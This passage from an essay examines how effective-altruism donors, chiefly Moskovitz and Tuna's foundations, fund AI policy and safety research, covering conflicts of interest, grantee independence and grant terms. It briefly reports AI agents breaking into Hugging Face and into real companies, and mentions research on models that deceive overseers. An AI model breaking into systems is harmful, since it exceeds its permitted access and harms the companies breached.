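Open Philanthropy paid RAND, and RAND helped to write the order, which proves a connection between the donors and the policy. Proving that the donors directed the policy would take further evidence, such as a grant that required a particular recommendation or an analyst who changed position once the money came. Bordelon's October investigation contains neither, though it does report some suggestive timing. On 19 April 2023, in the same month as the first RAND grant, Alstott emailed a licensing proposal that he said about 40 congressional staffers had already seen, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the draft was not final. But an Open Philanthropy grant takes months to arrange, so the dates don't establish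 whether the money encouraged the proposal or went to people who already held that view.

The second explanation seems to me a likelier description of how the funder works, since a donor who can choose people like Matheny has little need to give them instructions. It also fits his career. Open Philanthropy funded CSET when he was its founding director and RAND when he was its chief executive, and it let him decide how to spend both of the 2023 grants.

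The donors' influence also had limits. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that by 2024 IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch were lobbying against strict rules for advanced AI. Representative Ted Lieu, who a year earlier had said he was "freaked out" by such systems, now wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. Industry has kept its own access to Congress. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet companies that want Congress to override state AI laws.

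In May 2026, with the donors' allies out of power, the Trump administration was close to adopting many of the Biden-era AI policies it had attacked, according to Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* (2026). The donors' grants are a poor explanation for that change, since the officials making it were openly hostile to the effective altruism movement.

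### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2016, Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. The following year, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Levine said the grant supported safety work and bought no shares. Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business.

His links to Anthropic have lasted longer. He took part in its $124 million funding round in 2021, and told Politico two years later that any returns would go "entirely" back into philanthropy. Several of the personal ties that Bordelon listed have since changed:

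| Person | Tie | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Anthropic investor and non-voting board observer | The couple moved the shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 |
| Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy | Anthropic board member, with no financial interest | Left the board in May 2024 |
| Jason Matheny, RAND | Member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Left the trust in December 2023 |
| Holden Karnofsky, formerly Open Philanthropy | OpenAI board member; husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei | Left OpenAI's board in 2021; later joined Anthropic |

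Cruz's letter still described Matheny as a trustee nine months after he had left. But Karnofsky's tie to Anthropic has become closer. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him, so a founder of the field's largest funder now works for a company whose safety the funder's grantees assess.

The couple moved their shares to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling them, according to The New York Times's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). The newspaper put the stake's current value at "billions", and Levine declined to name the nonprofit. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the recipient as Moskovitz's "charity" and says the stake was reportedly worth about $500 million in 2025. A tax filing could show where the shares are, but the latest one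 on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page, which lists total assets of $7.94 billion, is for 2024, before the transfer.

Giving the shares away addresses the suspicion that Moskovitz and Tuna want safety rules in order to get richer. Their philanthropy still benefits from Anthropic's success, because a nonprofit with more valuable shares can give more away. But Moskovitz's public statements suggest that he is not trying to raise the share price. On the day Anthropic listed, he said that it and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing".

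Coefficient Giving has since adopted a stricter rule for its own investments. It will donate any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity, to keep its policy work "credibly independent", according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The rule applies only to future shares, so it does not determine what happens to the couple's Anthropic stake.

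### Who pays the evaluators?

In 2026 critics extended the argument from policy advice to the testing of AI models. They say an outside evaluator cannot be fully independent if its donors grow richer along with the companies it examines. They usually cite Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving awarded $36.6 million in November 2025. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating with two researchers from METR, another evaluator. TNW called the result the closest thing to an independent audit of a leading laboratory's worst incident.

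The donors' financial interest is real, but it could bias Redwood only indirectly. If the Anthropic stake is worth $2 billion, the least that "billions" can mean, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the nonprofit holding it $200 million, more than five times Redwood's grant. For that to bias the research, Redwood's staff would have to soften their findings to protect a donor's overall budget. Donors with Anthropic shares also have a reason to want gentle treatment of Anthropic and harsh treatment of its competitors, so an investigation of OpenAI is little evidence of whether Redwood would go easy on Anthropic. A better test would be to compare Redwood's findings on Anthropic's models with those of evaluators who have no such donor.

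Berger defends the arrangement by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Governments move slowly, and the American and British AI institutes have struggled to keep staff. He told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want" the companies "regulating themselves". That is a good argument for philanthropic money, but not for relying on donors with a stake in one of the companies. Such donors would become more common with the many donations expected from AI company shares.

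The commentator Kevin Bass took the charge much further in a post on X on 14 September 2026, arguing that Anthropic's rising value pays for evaluators and for alarming journalism, that this journalism increases demand for regulation, and that all the organisations involved depend on Anthropic not failing (Bass, 2026). Bass described METR as "on Anthropic's payroll", but even in this account the money comes through a donor's foundation. Unlike an employer, a donor with Anthropic shares cannot sack the evaluator for a bad report.

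### The attack from the right

Republicans had been using Politico's findings for two years by then. In a 2024 letter, Cruz treated AI safety as a cover for controlling speech and wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". In April 2026 the conservative Washington Examiner obtained documents showing that Matheny, while working in Biden's White House, had hired Ben Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan helped design limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged Trump to keep such limits.

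The documents show that Buchanan was connected to the donors, but they do not show that the donors directed him. Georgetown University kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the donors were not covering his pay. Buchanan said he had followed the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner acknowledged that his ties to CSET did not mean its donors had dictated his views, and that donors often support people who already agree with them.

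Trump officials criticized effective altruism less carefully. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called its ideology "dangerous". The Pentagon posted its slogan against the movement in mid-September. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump’s AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) explains the campaign as a way to discredit fears about AI before they turn into laws. The administration worried that regulation would help China and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. Raji had wanted Congress to regulate AI more, and sooner, so the officials were using a critique of the donors for nearly the opposite purpose.

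The argument about journalism continued into October, when Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was funding coverage of AI. Such grants may affect which stories people read. But a Politico poll cited by Nolan and Forlini found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and by then people had also read about AI agents breaking into real companies.

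## What does accepting this money mean for a researcher?

Donors can change what researchers study or say without instructing them. Luke Muehlhauser gave the funder's side in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's grantees often disagree with the funder and with each other, and sometimes push for nearly opposite policies. He said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI poses such a risk. He added that most of its AI money had gone to training people and producing basic knowledge, because his team was unsure how large the risks were and what would reduce them.

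Oliver Habryka replied the same day. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the LessWrong website. Lightcone had lost Open Philanthropy's support, so he had both inside knowledge and a grievance. He thought Open Philanthropy had become a middleman and that applicants' prospects depended on what Good Ventures would fund. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. He also believed that most projects Good Ventures turned away never found another donor, though he said he would not be surprised if 60% did.

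Muehlhauser agreed on 19 November that "OP is funding" had become a confusing phrase, but he denied the 95% figure, especially for his own team. They disagreed partly because Habryka's count left out grants that other donors would have made anyway. By 2025 other donors supplied about a fifth of the money Open Philanthropy directed across all causes, so 95% is now too high for the organisation as a whole. Habryka's main point still holds. Nearly every grant that staff approve gets paid, but staff can avoid proposing grants they know the donor would dislike.

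### The right-of-centre dispute

In an earlier discussion, Habryka had made the stronger claim that Open Philanthropy would not fund any policy work "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. Austin, another forum user, quoted this claim in reply to Tremlett (2024), *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*. Zachary Robinson, then head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered, "This is false." Habryka asked for evidence and offered some of his own. He had given a language model a list of 151 grants from 2024, and it had found no right-of-centre American policy group among the recipients. When asked about left-of-centre grants, it found 11. This is weak evidence about AI policy, because those 11 included grants to housing reform groups and the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and none was for work on AI.

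Muehlhauser then conceded part of the claim, saying that Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Another user asked which kinds, and he did not say. He insisted that the limits were much narrower than Habryka believed. He also said that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, for conservative groups working on catastrophic AI risk, but that his team lacked good proposals.

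Habryka thought the funders had partly caused the shortage, and he may well be right. Someone who expects a refusal is unlikely to spend a year building an organisation to apply for funding, so a lack of proposals is poor evidence that the funding restrictions did no harm. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. Until then the uncertainty was itself harmful. A forum user called Jason had pointed out that people choosing a career need to know when a field's dominant funder won't support their niche.

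### Topics and people

Funders influence topics most openly when they announce what they want. In its *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, Open Philanthropy asked applicants to prepare for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. An accompanying guide described 21 research directions and about a hundred example projects. That is a wide choice, but a researcher who needs money has an obvious reason to pick one of the 21 directions.

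Medicine has better evidence on how sponsorship affects research, with separate reviews of its effects on topics and on conclusions. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018) reviewed 36 studies and found that companies favour questions about products they can sell. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about 1.3 times as often as other studies.

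The finding on topics applies well to AI safety, because every funder has to choose what to pay for. The finding on conclusions applies less well, because a drug company profits from a particular result, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna have no product that a paper on deceptive models could help sell. The closest parallel to a drug trial is a study of Anthropic's models, since the couple has invested in the company. A funder who is convinced that AI is dangerous may also be keener to renew a grant if the research found danger, a risk that studies of commercial sponsorship do not measure.

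Funders' choice of people probably matters more than their choice of topics. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. They also recruit founders, so a researcher's prospects can depend on whether one of these few dozen people has heard of them. One Open Philanthropy team's job was to find people who might become "helpful partners, critics, and grantees". The team deserves credit for including critics, but it was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", and a critic who comes up through such a programme is likely to share many of the funder's assumptions.

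### What grantees leave unsaid

Habryka's "honest best guess" was that publicly criticizing Moskovitz or Good Ventures could cost someone a grant. He thought criticism of Open Philanthropy itself mattered much less. In his account, which he labelled as speculation, the funder never asks for silence, but people who fail to take the hint get less money. He also doubted, though he was quite unsure, that Redwood Research could still get money from Open Philanthropy, but Redwood received a $36.6 million grant in November 2025.

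In January 2025 Muehlhauser posted about 30 examples of his colleagues and grantees criticising leading AI companies. Two came from journalists at Vox's Future Perfect. When Habryka queried the list, Muehlhauser acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect. The other examples are decent evidence that a grantee can attack an AI company and keep its funding, but they have little bearing on Habryka's claim, which was about attacking the donor.

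In a forum exchange about his giving, Moskovitz took Habryka's word that his decisions had had a "chilling effect" on staff at Open Philanthropy. He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

Some of the pressure may come from the community rather than the money. A forum writer called titotal, who thinks the fears about AI are overblown, described "massive social pressure" in EA circles to take them seriously, and suspected that some people privately think the fears are nonsense but say something more diplomatic. Matthew Barnett, who also leans sceptical, had not felt much of this pressure, but complained that people had mostly ignored his arguments.

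Habryka named no grantee who had lost money for criticising Moskovitz. This is weaker evidence that criticism is safe than it may seem, because grantees who keep quiet would not lose their grants for speaking out. A confidential survey asking grantees what they had decided not to publish would be better evidence than either man's examples.

### When the donor leaves

A researcher can do good work and still lose a grant. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not take on new causes in the near term. The cuts were less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Good Ventures said that it had made the decision itself, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, that the value of the grantees' work was not the reason, and that its leaders had too much to handle. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) apologised to the grantees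 and called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially in work on catastrophic risks. In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz listed "energy, attention, stress, political influence" as things he had less of than money.

The cuts included work on wild animals and on farmed invertebrates such as shrimp. Good Ventures also declined to start funding research on whether digital minds could matter morally, although it reopened to that subject in October 2025. Answering Tremlett's question, a staff member at the research group Rethink Priorities thought the change had cost the group significant money for digital sentience research, but called this estimate speculative.

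A grant that is small for the donor can be half of a grantee's income. According to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, Open Philanthropy was giving $2 million a year to Wild Animal Initiative, which supports research on wild animal welfare. This was about half the group's budget. Open Philanthropy suddenly announced that it would end this funding, though the existing grant ran until 30 June 2026, two years after the announcement. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, then promised about $1 million for the second half of 2026.

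Even with that much warning, the group planned to cut the money it passes on to other researchers from $2 million to $670,000, according to *Wild Animal Initiative 2024 review and 2025 plans*. That two-thirds cut would affect scientists who may never have dealt with Good Ventures.

A hypothetical AI safety group shows how much the donor's share matters. Suppose the group spends $1 million a year, holds $300,000 in reserve and gets 80% of its budget from one donor. If the donor leaves and nothing else changes, the group is short by $800,000 a year, or about $66,667 a month:

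$300,000 ÷ $66,667 = 4.5 months.

If the donor gave only 40%, the shortfall would be $33,333 a month and the reserve would last nine months. The more dependent group could also last nine months by immediately cutting spending by 40%, but for most research groups that means laying people off.

### What to settle before accepting

Many applicants underestimate the value of notice of non-renewal. For the group that relies on one donor for 80% of its budget, six months' notice is worth $400,000, more than its whole reserve. A final grant to cover the transition helps in a similar way. Open Philanthropy gave New York University's wild animal programme $200,000 in July 2024 as an "exit grant", according to Longterm Wiki's *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)*. Payment in advance also helps, since a donor who changes course can't easily take back money the group already has.

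Researchers should also check what the money may pay for. General support lets a group work on whatever turns out to be important, while a project grant commits it to the plan in the application. Anyone accepting a project grant should ask what happens if the first results make the rest of the plan pointless.

The agreement should also let researchers publish without the funder's approval, including results the funder dislikes. A funder can reasonably ask for a draft to correct factual errors, but the agreement should set a deadline for its comments, because otherwise a slow reply could block publication. Think tanks that say they are independent could support that claim by publishing this part of their agreements.

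Researchers should disclose both the organisation that recommended the grant and the donor that paid it. An expert testifying to lawmakers should also state roughly what share of their employer's budget the donor supplies. A legislator would want to know whether "We receive support from Good Ventures" means 2% of the budget or 80%.

The hardest problem arises when the donor has ties to a company the researcher studies. Muehlhauser wrote that some organisations may prefer funders without his organisation's connections to AI companies. A researcher who takes the couple's money and tests Anthropic's models should at least mention the couple's investment in the company in the paper. Full disclosure may be impossible, though, while the name of the nonprofit that holds the shares remains secret. A sensible researcher would ask for the name privately before accepting the money, and look for another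 funder for that study if no answer came.

### Other money in 2026

Some of the obvious alternative funders also have ties to Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already draws heavily on Moskovitz, and its founding donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led the 2021 round in which Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who set up Schmidt Sciences with his wife Wendy, also invested in that round. Both funders can reduce a researcher's dependence on Coefficient, but neither is an obvious choice for someone who wants to avoid donors who have invested in Anthropic.

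Governments don't need AI shares to rise, but they have their own interests. Ministers want results that suit their policies, and a change of government can end a programme. Public money can also include company money, as in the British government's alignment fund. A researcher paid from that fund should ask whether the companies have any say in choosing projects.

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, which gives it a clearer conflict of interest than any of these. Its terms can still be generous. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, about $307,000 each on average, with no restrictions on use and no requirement to choose OpenAI's products. But the money is for local services, the arts and journalism, not safety research.

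Smaller funders have definite views about how AI should develop. Astralis Foundation offered around $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* favours decentralised AI and gives priority to people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. A researcher who thinks safety requires limiting AI development to a few tightly controlled laboratories would be a poor fit for that programme.

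Humanity AI is the largest attempt to fund the work that critics of effective altruism want. Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, launched the five-year, $500 million initiative in October 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists its priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security. "Security" here includes driverless cars and automated credit decisions. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes the coalition's aim as reducing developers' control over AI.

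Humanity AI's first pooled grants, announced in May 2026, included $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and Gebru's DAIR, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The first round totaled $8 million, less than a quarter of Redwood's $36.6 million.

These foundations set an agenda too. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, a $10 million competition that opened in September 2026, offers American groups between $75,000 and $1 million for up to three years, paid upfront where possible. But Humanity AI excludes projects that are mainly research, and it wants the people AI affects to lead the work. If a project uses AI models, Humanity AI gives priority to open ones, which anyone can download. A union challenging surveillance at work would be a strong candidate. An academic studying bias in a company's closed model would first have to turn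 the study into a campaign or a community project, and someone studying whether models deceive their overseers would probably still need money from Coefficient or another safety funder.
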